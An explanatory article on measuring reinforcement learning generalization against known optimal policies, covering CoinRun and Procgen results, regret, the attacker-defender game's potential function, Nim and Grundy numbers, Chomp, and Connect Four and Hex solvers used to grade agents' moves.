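# Measuring reinforcement learning generalization against a known optimal policy

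## What an average reward does and does not say

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it sometimes receives a number, the reward, which the designers set up to be high when things go well. The agent has to learn from the rewards which actions are right, because nobody tells it.

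Researchers usually grade an agent by the average reward it collects, since the point of training is to raise that reward. Average reward measures the outcomes of the agent's decisions. In some games and constructed tasks, researchers also know the best action in every position, so they can grade the decisions themselves.

### States, actions and values

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a toy problem with five cells in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells (upper, middle or lower), and the episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

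The **state** is the situation the agent faces, here the cell it occupies. An **action** is something it can do, here a move up or down. The **reward** is the 1 it receives for leaving through the bottom. A **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always move down" or "toss a coin". The **return** is the total reward in an episode, and the usual score is the average return over many episodes. A coin-tossing agent that starts in the middle cell leaves through the bottom in half of its episodes, so it scores 0.5.

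Designers often discount late rewards, multiplying by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point earned on the first move counts in full, on the second move 0.9 and on the third 0.81. The optimal value function, $V^*(s)$, is the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$. For the upper cell it is 0.81, because the goal is three moves away. The optimal action-value function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards. Working it out for the whole column takes a minute:

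| Cell | $Q^*$ of moving up | $Q^*$ of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Lower | 0.81 | 1 |

An **optimal policy** is one that no other policy beats from any state. Here it is "always move down", and anyone can read it off the table by picking the larger number in each row. A problem can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

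$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any randomness. When the rules are known and there are few states, a computer can approximate $V^*$ by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. With γ below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But the work grows with the number of states, and a video game has far too many. For most tasks that people care about, nobody has a table of the optimal values.

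The choice of γ affects which actions are optimal. Without discounting (γ = 1), moving up from the middle cell has the same value as moving down, because the agent can always come back and collect the point later. An agent could then move between the middle and upper cells forever, choosing an action with the highest value every time but never collecting the point.

### Networks, self-play and tree search

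When a table would be too large, a neural network replaces it. In a typical video-game experiment, the network maps the screen image to a probability for each action, and training makes actions followed by high returns more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, does this while limiting how much each update changes the policy. In deep Q-networks (DQN), the network instead estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds of network produce outputs for states that did not appear in training, but those outputs may not be good.

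In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Tree search adds lookahead by trying out moves and replies from the current position before the program moves, then picking the move that turned out best.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that combines all of these. Its network starts from random weights and outputs move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. As Murphy explains, the probabilities control the breadth of the search, and the estimate lets the search stop before the end of the game. Training then raises the probabilities of the moves that the search favored. Programs built this way are called AlphaZero-style agents.

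### Training levels and test levels

For years, researchers tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) still described this as common practice. But an agent can do well on familiar levels by memorizing them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explicitly compared testing agents where they were trained to testing on the training data, which would be an elementary mistake in other branches of machine learning.

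The usual remedy is to train on some levels, test on others without any further learning, and report the drop. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this **generalization gap** as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{train}) - R(\pi, \text{test})$$

where $R$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on each set of levels.

CoinRun is the historical example. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it as a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A random seed fixes each level, so the supply of fresh levels is practically endless. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, for 256 million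 time steps each. They then measured each agent over 10,000 episodes, and repeated the whole experiment five times. They also compared two networks, a small three-layer one (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). Some of the results, as the percentage of levels solved:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN train / test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN train / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.85 / 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 / 80.25 | 18.91 |
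| 2,000 | 92.65 / 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 / 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 / 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 / 97.77 | 0.27 |

Even after training on 500 levels, the small network failed on almost three in ten new levels. The experiment was strong evidence that agents should be tested on levels they weren't trained on, and I think few people in the field would now dispute that.

The table also shows that a smaller gap does not always mean better performance on the test levels. The small network trained on 16,000 levels has a much smaller gap than the deeper one trained on 2,000 (1.66 against 6.90), but it solves fewer test levels.

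### When the best possible score is unknown

Average reward is easier to interpret in CoinRun because every level has one coin of the same value, so the maximum reward is the same on every level. In most tasks, the maximum varies between levels.

The gap between average training and test rewards doesn't show how much worse an agent plays on test levels unless we also know the highest reward possible on each set of levels. Suppose an agent averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on its test levels, a gap of 3. If the maximum is 10 points on each training level and 6 on each test level, the agent misses an average of one point per level in training and plays the test levels perfectly. If the maximum is 10 on the test levels too, it misses an average of four points per test level. An agent can also play worse in testing when the gap is zero. If it averages 6 points on both sets, and the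 maximum is 6 in training and 10 in testing, it plays perfectly in training but misses 40% of the possible reward in testing.

Regret separates these cases. *TRACED* (2025), a paper on generating training levels, defines regret as the optimal policy's expected reward minus the agent's, and notes that the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) also notes that levels may differ in the return they allow, so nobody can know the true regret on a level without an oracle, meaning an exact source of the best value.

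If the training and test levels come from the same generator and there are many of both, their average ceilings should nearly agree, so differences in ceiling are mostly not a problem. They become one when the tester deliberately changes the conditions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended CoinRun into Procgen, a suite of sixteen games with easy and hard settings, and gives an approximate maximum reward for each game at each setting. The maximum is 64 on easy and 35 on hard for the shooting game StarPilot, and 13 on easy and 20 on hard for the digging game Miner. An agent that always played at the ceiling would therefore lose 29 points on moving from easy to hard in StarPilot and gain 7 in Miner, with no change in the quality of its play.

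Even these maxima are not equally reliable. The Procgen team found the maximum trivial to compute for eleven of the games, and for three others they averaged the best achievable reward over many generated levels. They had no such figure for StarPilot and FruitBot, so they trained an agent for 8 billion time steps and used its score. They watched the agent play and judged it very close to optimal. That may well be right, but the score is not a proven maximum.

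Even if the highest achievable average reward is the same for training and test levels, the gap between the two scores doesn't show how close an agent is to optimal unless that maximum is known. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level, agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.23 in training and 12.21 in testing, which would be almost perfect generalization judged by the gap alone. But with unlimited levels and about three times as much training, the average rose to around 20, which Cobbe and colleagues described as apparently "reasonably near optimal", so the earlier agents had been playing equally badly on both sets.

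Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy, which has learned nothing, is likely to have a gap of about zero. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) therefore reports how random play scores on the same levels as trained agents. In Heist, a Procgen maze game with locks and keys, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones. Random play scored 3.15 on the unseen levels. The gap of 3.94 therefore reflects real progress on the training levels and no detectable skill on the new ones. The agents were only modestly trained, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. The random score is useful and easy to measure, but it marks only the bottom of the scale, and Keshari reports no reference for the top.

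### Mistakes that leave no mark on the score

Knowing the highest achievable reward would let us calculate how much reward an agent missed, but not where it went wrong. A CoinRun character that jumps into a saw at the first obstacle scores zero, and so does one that plays well for 300 steps and fails at the last obstacle. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, complained that relying on high scores makes it "hard to analyze where errors are occurring or evaluate generalization".

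In games, an agent's win rate also depends on its opponent. A tic-tac-toe agent that fails to block two in a row will lose to a competent player, but it may beat a careless one who overlooks the winning square, and the blunder is then recorded as part of a win. Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess programs such as AlphaZero, rank players relative to each other but don't measure how far the best of them is from perfect play. A good result against a strong opponent also doesn't guarantee one against a weak opponent. Raghu and colleagues trained agents against an optimal opponent and found that they did worse against one that was, in theory, easier to beat.

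An average return also leaves out the states that the agent's own policy never reaches. If an agent always takes the same corridor, its average return doesn't measure how well it would act in the rest of the building. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested agents in states that differed only slightly from the ones they normally visited. The agents made poor decisions there, although nobody had chosen the states to make them fail.

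In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Testing on any number of new standard levels would not have revealed this, because the coin is at the end of those too.

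### Grading the decisions

The alternative is to compare each action with the best one available in the same state. In the earlier column of cells, suppose an agent starts in the lower cell, moves up, and then moves down twice. It reaches the goal, so a scorer who counts only goals would give it a perfect score. Its discounted return of 0.81 shows that it could have done better, but not which step was wrong. The table of $Q^*$ values shows that the first move lost 0.19, because it was worth 0.81 and the best available move was worth 1. The other two moves were optimal.

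A grader with such a table can judge a move without waiting for the end of the episode or for an opponent good enough to punish the error. The grader can also place the agent in any cell, including one that its own policy would never enter, and see which way it moves. The test still works if one set of levels offers more reward than another, because the grader compares each action with the best action in that state.

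All of this depends on knowing the right values, which are not available for most video games. Raghu and colleagues found a suitable task in a family of two-player games that mathematicians had already solved. These games are hard enough to challenge a learning agent, yet a simple formula gives the best move from every position.

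## The attacker-defender game: best play given by a formula

The task that Raghu and colleagues chose is the attacker-defender game. One player, the attacker, tries to get a piece to the top of a board. The other, the defender, tries to destroy all the pieces before that happens. The board has levels numbered from 0 to K, and the pieces can start on any level below the top. Each turn has three steps:

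1. The attacker splits the remaining pieces into two parts, A and B.
2. The defender chooses one part and destroys it.
3. Every piece in the other part moves up one level.

The attacker wins as soon as a piece reaches level K, and the defender wins if the board is empty before then. Both players see the whole board, and the rules involve no chance. Since every surviving piece climbs one level per turn, the game ends within K turns and cannot be a draw.

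### Where the game comes from

The idea behind the formula is older than the attacker-defender game. In *On a Combinatorial Game*, Erdős and Selfridge (1973) studied games in which two players take turns claiming elements, and the first to own every element of some set on an agreed list wins. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the elements are the nine squares and the sets are the eight lines of three. Erdős and Selfridge asked when the second player can stop the first from winning.

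Suppose every set has n elements. Their strategy gives each set that the second player hasn't yet blocked a value of $2^{n-j}$, where j is the number of elements the first player still needs. A set therefore doubles in value each time the first player claims one of its elements. The second player always claims the element whose sets have the largest total value. This removes at least as much value as the first player's next move can add, so the total never grows from one round to the next. If the list has fewer than $2^{n-1}$ sets, the total stays below $2^n$, the value of a completed set.

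The theorem doesn't cover every game in which the second player can avoid losing. For lines of three, it applies only if there are fewer than four lines. Tic-tac-toe has eight, but the second player can still force a draw with careful play.

In 1994, the mathematician Joel Spencer published an analysis of what he called the tenure game, in which the same doubling solves every position. *Games Mathematicians Play* (Spencer, 2007) describes it as a contest between Paul, who chairs a university department, and Carole, the dean. Each year Paul gives Carole a promotion list. She either promotes everyone on it and fires everyone else, or fires everyone on it and promotes everyone else. Carole wins if nobody gets tenure. Paul is the attacker, Carole is the defender, and the faculty are the pieces. Raghu and colleagues proposed the game as a test for reinforcement learning in 2017 and presented the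 work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018.

### What a piece is worth

The game is easiest to analyze when all the pieces start on level 0. The defender can then destroy the part with more pieces each turn, so at most half the pieces survive. If the game starts with fewer than $2^K$ pieces, none can survive K turns. With K = 3 and seven pieces, for example, at most three survive the first turn, one the second and none the third.

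Counting pieces stops working when they stand on different levels, because one piece just below the top is more dangerous than several at the bottom. The fix is to weight each piece by how close it is to the top. A piece on level l counts $2^{-(K-l)}$, and the sum over the board is the **potential**:

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{l=0}^{K} n_l \, 2^{-(K-l)}$$

Here S is the position and $n_l$ is the number of pieces on level l. With K = 3, a piece has weight 1/8 on level 0, 1/4 on level 1, 1/2 on level 2 and 1 on level 3. Moving up one level doubles a piece's weight. Three pieces on level 0 and one on level 2 have a potential of 3/8 + 1/2 = 7/8.

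Spencer proved that the defender can force a win if the potential is below 1, and that otherwise the attacker can. Computing the potential, which is a single sum, therefore gives the game value of any position.

### Why the defender wins below 1

The earlier steps of one of the two proofs show where the weights come from. Suppose the defender ignores the board and tosses a coin each turn to decide which part to destroy. Each piece then has a 1/2 chance of being destroyed and a 1/2 chance of moving up, whichever part the attacker puts it in. A piece on level l has to survive K − l turns to reach the top, so its chance of getting there is $2^{-(K-l)}$, which is its weight in the potential.

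Adding these chances over all the pieces gives the expected number that reach the top, assuming play continues after the first arrival. That number is the potential, and the attacker can't change it by splitting the pieces differently. Pieces in the same part have the same outcome, but this doesn't affect the total because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

If the potential is below 1, the chance that at least one piece reaches the top is also below 1, since it can't be larger than the expected number of arrivals. So the coin-tossing defender has some chance of winning against every attacker. But in a finite game with no draws, no luck and no hidden information, one player must be able to force a win. That player must be the defender, because an attacker who could force a win would beat the coin-tosser every time.

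This argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't give any of its moves. Spencer calls the next step "derandomization", which replaces the coin with a definite rule: destroy the part with the higher potential.

To see why the rule works, call the part with the higher potential A and the other part B. The defender destroys A, and every piece in B moves up a level and doubles its weight, so the new potential is 2φ(B). Since φ(B) is no larger than φ(A), we have

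$$2\phi(B) \le \phi(A) + \phi(B) = \phi(S)$$

The potential therefore never rises while the defender follows the rule, so if it starts below 1, it stays below 1. A piece on level K would by itself add 1 to the potential, so no piece ever reaches that level.

In the position with potential 7/8, for example, the attacker's best try is to separate the single piece on level 2 from the three on level 0. A defender who counts pieces would destroy the three and lose at once. The table shows the game when the defender destroys the part with the higher potential, and the last column gives the result of the other choice on each turn.

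| Position | Potential | Attacker's split | After destroying the higher part | After destroying the lower part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on level 0, one on level 2 | 7/8 | The one (1/2), the three (3/8) | 3/4 | A piece reaches level 3 |
| Three on level 1 | 3/4 | Two (1/2), one (1/4) | 1/2 | 1, a lost position |
| One on level 2 | 1/2 | The one (1/2), nothing (0) | 0, and the defender wins | A piece reaches level 3 |

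Each of the three turns has only one correct answer, but other positions can have more. With K = 3 and five pieces on level 0, the attacker might split them into three and two. Destroying the three leaves a potential of 1/2, and destroying the two leaves 3/4. Both are below 1, so both moves are in the optimal move set. The rule always gives a move in that set, but a defender who sometimes departs from the rule may still be playing perfectly.

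The rule is also right in positions that the defender ought to lose. A defender facing a potential of 1 or more can win only if the attacker makes a split in which one part has a potential below 1/2. Destroying the higher part keeps the lower one, which brings the potential back under 1. A defender who follows the rule therefore takes every chance to win, including those created by the attacker's mistakes.

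### The attacker's side

The attacker needs to keep the potential at 1 or more. It can do so by splitting the pieces into two parts, each with a potential of at least 1/2, because whichever part survives then doubles to at least 1. The game ends after at most K turns, and a board with a potential of at least 1 isn't empty, so some piece must have reached the top. With K = 3 and eight pieces on level 0, the attacker halves the pieces each turn, so four reach level 1, two reach level 2, and one reaches level 3. With seven pieces, the attacker loses if the defender plays well.

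Spencer proved that such a split always exists by giving a procedure for building one, which may put pieces from every level in both parts. An agent that could make any split of this kind would have to choose how many pieces from each level go into A, and the number of possible actions soon becomes unmanageable for a learning agent. For example, with K = 20, two pieces on level 0 and one on each level from 1 to 19 have a potential of exactly 1. These 21 pieces can be divided in about 1.6 million ways, treating the two on level 0 as interchangeable.

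Raghu and colleagues got around the problem by proving that the attacker never needs the complicated splits. Whenever the potential is at least 1, there is a level l such that A can take everything above l, B can take everything below it, and the pieces on level l can be divided so that each part has a potential of at least 1/2. They called an attacker that plays this way a prefix-attacker, because A contains the first pieces when all the pieces are ordered by level.

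To prove this, we order the pieces from the highest level to the lowest and move them into A one at a time until A's potential reaches 1/2. When the next piece comes from level l, everything already in A is on level l or higher, so A's potential and 1/2 are both whole multiples of that piece's weight. If A is still short of 1/2, it is short by at least that weight, so adding the piece can't overshoot. A therefore reaches exactly 1/2, and since the whole board has potential at least 1, B has at least 1/2.

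Suppose K = 3, with three pieces on level 1 and two on level 0. The potential is 3/4 + 1/4 = 1. Two of the level 1 pieces go into A, which is complete when its potential reaches 1/2. The third level 1 piece and both level 0 pieces go into B, whose potential is also 1/2.

With this theorem, the attacker's network only has to output the level where the cut falls. The game program puts the pieces above that level in one part and the pieces below it in the other, then divides the pieces at that level to make the two parts as equal as possible. For K = 20 this leaves 21 possible actions, however many pieces there are. The network can still represent an optimal policy, so the smaller set of actions doesn't reduce the number of games the attacker can win.

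A small change to the rules can remove an exact solution like this. *European tenure games* analyzes a variant in which the dean sends people back to the lowest rung instead of firing them. With d people starting there, the paper proves that the value of the game is at most $\lfloor \log_2 d + \log_2 \log_2 d + 1.98 \rfloor$ and at least $\lfloor \log_2 d + \log_2 \log_2 d \rfloor$ (the brackets mean rounding down). For 1,024 people, those bounds leave 13, 14 and 15 as possible values, which is too imprecise for marking individual moves right or wrong.

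### Two ways to make the game harder

An experimenter can adjust the difficulty with two settings, the starting potential and the number of levels.

A starting potential closer to 1 leaves the defender less room for error. A defender in a winning position loses it only by keeping a part with a potential of at least 1/2. The destroyed part then has a potential of at most φ − 1/2, so the two parts must differ by at least 1 − φ. At a potential of 0.8, every losing mistake involves parts that differ by 0.2 or more, which is a fairly obvious error. At 0.95, the difference may be only 0.05. The attacker's task, by contrast, gets easier as the starting potential rises. At exactly 1, the attacker must split the potential perfectly evenly, while above 1 the splits can be somewhat uneven.

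Raising K makes the game longer. The agent finds out whether it won only at the end, so with more levels it gets less feedback per move and has more moves that could explain the result. The number of possible positions also grows very quickly. Raghu and colleagues sketch a proof that the number of positions with a potential of exactly 1 grows like 2 to a power between $0.25K^2$ and $0.5K^2$. For K = 20, that would be between $2^{100}$ and $2^{200}$. A table of the best move for each position would be too large to store, but calculating the potential of any one position only requires adding up 21 terms.

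A perfect defender wins every game that starts with a potential below 1, whether K is 5 or 25, so the highest achievable score stays the same and every loss results from a mistake by the defender. This avoids the problem with StarPilot and Miner, where the maximum reward changed with the difficulty setting.

### What the learning algorithms made of it

The defender's rule compares φ(A) with φ(B), each a weighted sum of the numbers of pieces on each level. A linear network, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, can represent this rule exactly. Raghu and colleagues therefore started by training a linear network to play the defender. Its 2(K + 1) inputs were the numbers of pieces on each level in A and in B.

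The opponent was a hand-written attacker that mostly played optimally and occasionally used a weaker strategy for exploration. The researchers drew starting positions at random from those with a chosen potential. They compared PPO and DQN with a third algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns to estimate how good each state is and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than estimated. All three came from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of implementations.

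PPO and A2C had trouble with the linear network on the harder settings, even though it can represent the optimal policy. Both did better with deeper networks. DQN did surprisingly well with the linear network, and a deeper one mainly made its results more consistent.

It isn't obvious why the extra layers helped. The linear model still did worse than models with one or two hidden layers when it was given a temperature, a factor that makes the network's choice between its two moves more or less decisive. Another possible reason is the range of weights that the network has to learn. With K = 20, a piece on level 19 counts about half a million times as much as a piece on level 0, and a learning algorithm that adjusts all the weights in small steps may take a long time to learn such different values. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they show that a simple optimal policy can be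 hard to learn, so a failure on a more complicated task isn't good evidence that the network was too small.

With the deeper networks, all three algorithms still got noticeably worse as the game got harder. Their order depended on which setting changed:

- **Starting potential.** DQN's results varied less than those of the other two, but PPO mostly matched or beat it.
- **Number of levels.** PPO held up better than DQN as K grew. A2C varied most and did worst.

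The researchers ran each algorithm with three random seeds and plotted the lowest, average and highest result. Three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. The best of the algorithms also beat random search, a much cruder method that tries random changes to the network's weights and follows the ones that score well.

These results also date from 2018 and come from standard implementations. PPO and A2C are both policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Researchers are still studying how well such methods perform in games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the question for games with hidden information.

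### Learning to attack, and learning both sides

Raghu and colleagues used the prefix theorem to train attackers too, against a defender that always played the optimal rule. DQN, the steadiest algorithm for the linear defender, did very poorly at training attackers. Its average reward stayed below −0.8 even at K = 5 with the best settings they found. PPO and A2C did better, but their results varied a lot with K, which now affects both the length of the game and the number of actions.

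They then trained an attacker and a defender together, each with its own network. The attacker generally did worse than it had against the fixed optimal defender. With K = 15 and a starting potential of 1.1, the PPO attacker trained against the optimal defender learned to beat it, while the attacker trained alongside a learning defender lost. Since the potential was above 1, the attacker could have won from the starting position, and it lost because of its own bad splits. Without the theorem, an observer might have concluded that the defender had the better side of the game.

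In full self-play, a single network can play both roles if it can judge which of two groups of pieces has the higher potential. The defender uses this judgment to choose which group to destroy. The attacker, who chooses where to divide the ordered pieces, can use it in a binary search. It cuts the pieces in the middle, compares the two sides, moves the cut into the side with the higher potential, and repeats until the sides are as even as possible.

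The researchers trained such a network with DQN, which had been the quickest to reach consistent comparisons, and tested its defender against the hand-written attacker from the earlier experiments. This defender did significantly better than defenders trained against that attacker. Self-play may have helped by producing a wider range of splits, though the test doesn't separate this from the other changes in training.

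### Asking the network simple questions

Because the formula covers every position, the researchers could also test whether a trained defender had learned a particular fact about the game. The simplest test position had a single piece in one part and nothing in the other. A defender with even a basic grasp of the game would destroy the part containing the piece. The trained network sometimes destroyed the empty part instead, and the share of levels at which it made this mistake increased with K.

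These errors show that the network had failed to learn an elementary fact about the game, but most of them would not lose the game by themselves. If the defender spares a lone piece on level $l$, its potential doubles to $2^{-(K-l-1)}$. Unless the piece was one step from the top, this is still below 1, and the defender can win by destroying the piece on a later turn.

The researchers also compared the network's confidence in its moves with the true difference in potential between the two parts. Confidence rose with the difference over a wide range, as it should, but it did so even when the network chose the wrong move. The network could therefore be most confident in its wrong moves where the correct choice was clearest.

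## Other ways to know the best move

Few games have a formula as simple as the potential function of the attacker-defender game. For other tasks, researchers can use the theory of another solved game, solve a game by computer search, list every state of an ordinary benchmark, or design a task around an answer they chose in advance.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the complete theory of the game in 1901.

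To see who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying, so that each column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The result is the nim-sum, written with the symbol ⊕. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it is 2:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can force a win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero. A move changes the size of one heap, which flips at least one binary digit of the nim-sum, so any move from a nim-sum of zero makes it nonzero. From any nonzero nim-sum, some move makes it zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero takes the last counter.

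The same arithmetic gives the winning moves. If the nim-sum is X, a winning move changes a heap of size h to h ⊕ X. With X = 2, the heap of 3 would have to become 1, the heap of 4 would become 6, and the heap of 5 would become 7. Players can only remove counters, so the only winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1. Other positions have more than one winning move. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 7 have a nim-sum of 1, and a player can win by taking one counter from any of them.

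This oracle takes very little compute. Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games* that the time needed grows linearly with the number of heaps and only logarithmically with their sizes. But the nim-sum doesn't show how far away the end of the game is, and it doesn't rank the moves in a lost position. Every move from a nim-sum of zero loses against perfect play, so a grader can't mark any of them wrong, even if some would be much harder for a real opponent to answer correctly.

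### Grundy numbers and Chomp

Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position. (Chess is not, because White can't move Black's pieces.) In the 1930s, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently proved that every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided that the game is finite and the player who makes the last move wins. The size of that heap is the position's **Grundy number**:

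$$g(s) = \text{mex}\,\{\, g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable from } s \text{ in one move} \,\}$$

Here mex, short for "minimum excluded value", is the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that does not appear in the set. A position with no moves has Grundy number 0. The player to move loses exactly when the number is 0, so any move to a position with Grundy number 0 wins. If a position consists of independent parts, its Grundy number is the nim-sum of the parts' Grundy numbers. *Grundy Values of Node-Kayles on Level-Regular Trees* (2025) describes this rule as reducing a complex position to its connected pieces.

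Chomp is a good example of what this theory can and can't do. Players start with a rectangular grid and take turns choosing a square, which they remove along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever has to take it loses. To fit the rule about the last move, we can treat the poisoned square as one that nobody may take. The Grundy numbers for a 2×2 board are then:

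| Squares left | Grundy numbers one move away | Grundy number |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned square only | None | 0 |
| Poisoned square and one neighbor | 0 | 1 |
| Poisoned square and both neighbors | 1, 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

The first player should therefore take the square diagonally opposite the poisoned one. The same idea works on any larger square board, where the first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves two arms of equal length, which behave like two equal Nim heaps, so the first player can copy each of the opponent's moves. *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) also gives simple solutions for boards with one or two rows. With two rows, the player to move loses exactly when the row with the poisoned square is one square longer than the other.

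For most other boards, mathematicians know that the first player can win but have no formula for the winning moves. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019) sketches the argument. Suppose the first player removes only the corner farthest from the poison. If that move doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. That reply would have removed the corner anyway, so the first player could have opened with it. The first player has a winning opening move in either case, but the argument doesn't identify it.

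The number of winning first moves also varies by board. *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (2026) proves that three-row boards have exactly one, and a computer has checked the proof. The 8×10 board has two, and *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) found that the 10×42 board has three, which settled a challenge to find a board with three or more. An answer key therefore has to list every winning move.

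A computer can find the complete set by applying the mex rule to every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) did this for boards of up to 10×11 squares. The remaining squares always form a staircase shape, so a 10×11 board has just 352,716 positions, counting the empty one, while a 10×42 board has about 15.8 billion.

The theory therefore guarantees that Grundy numbers exist, but not that they are quick to compute. *Misère Greedy Nim and Misère Bounded Greedy Nim* (2025) describes the recursive method as enormously time-consuming and calls efficient formulas a major goal of the field. Some impartial games probably have no such formula. Zhou and Riis give the example of Node Kayles, in which players take turns removing a point and its neighbors from a network. It is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every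 large network.

### Solvers and stored solutions

When there is no formula, a computer can still search the game. What counts as solving it comes in three strengths:

- An **ultra-weak** solution proves who wins from the starting position, as the argument for Chomp does, but may not give any moves.
- A **weak** solution also gives each player a strategy that secures the best possible result from the start.
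- A **strong** solution gives best play from every legal position.

Jonathan Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that both players can secure a draw. Their solution is enough to play perfectly from the opening, but it doesn't cover every position that two weaker players might reach. Testing an agent in unfamiliar positions requires a strong solution, which covers every legal position, or a solver fast enough to work out any position on request.

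Connect Four has both. Players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved it in 1988, showing that the first player can force a win. Researchers now often use a solver by the programmer Pascal Pons. Pons explains in *Rules of the Game* that it finds the exact outcome of any position by alpha-beta search, a form of tree search that runs to the end of the game but skips moves that can't affect the result. For example, once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies.

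*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses this solver to grade agents, and reports that it evaluates every position in less than a second and most in under a tenth of a second. The solver also stores its earlier results and has a prepared book of openings. It is fast enough to grade thousands of positions, but not all of the game's roughly 4.5 trillion.

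*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes a program that finds every reachable position by working forward from the empty board, one move at a time. The program then works backward from the full boards to label each position as won, drawn or lost for the player to move. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, drawn if no move wins but at least one draws, and lost otherwise. To save memory, the program handles whole sets of positions at once, using a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions about the board.

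The job took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the finished table takes up 89.6 GB, or roughly one bit for every six positions. Much of the saving came from describing the board with 50 yes-or-no variables instead of the 85 an earlier method needed. The program ran out of memory with the earlier description. Other researchers had estimated that their approach would take 93 days on a larger machine.

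The ground truth in the table could already be obtained in practice. In 1995, John Tromp built a database of every position after eight moves, and a search can solve the later positions in seconds. Böck describes the game as effectively strongly solved by then. The advantage of the new table is that a grader can look up the result instead of searching for it.

The table also records only whether each position is a win, draw or loss. Böck added a separate search to find the fastest win or slowest defeat. With the table, the search took 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins on the 41st disc by starting in the center. Without the table, it took 128 seconds.

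Pons's solver includes this distance in its score. According to the formula Kong and colleagues give, a move that wins immediately scores (43 − m)/2, rounded down, where m is the number of discs already on the board. A win on the seventh disc therefore scores 18, and a win on the 41st scores 1. Losses have negative scores, with slower losses closer to zero. A grader who accepts only the highest-scoring move will count a slow but certain win as an error, even though it preserves the game value and belongs to the optimal move set. The distance is more useful in lost positions, where it can distinguish moves that delay the loss from moves that lose immediately.

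Hex is harder to search. Players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and one of them always succeeds. The 7×7 board has around 10²² positions. Boige and colleagues used a solver from the program MoHex. The solver uses facts specific to the game, such as patterns of stones that an opponent can no longer disconnect. It solves most positions in less than a minute on average, but is far slower than Pons's solver. Boige and colleagues tested agents on 445 Hex positions, compared with two sets of 1,500 for Connect Four.

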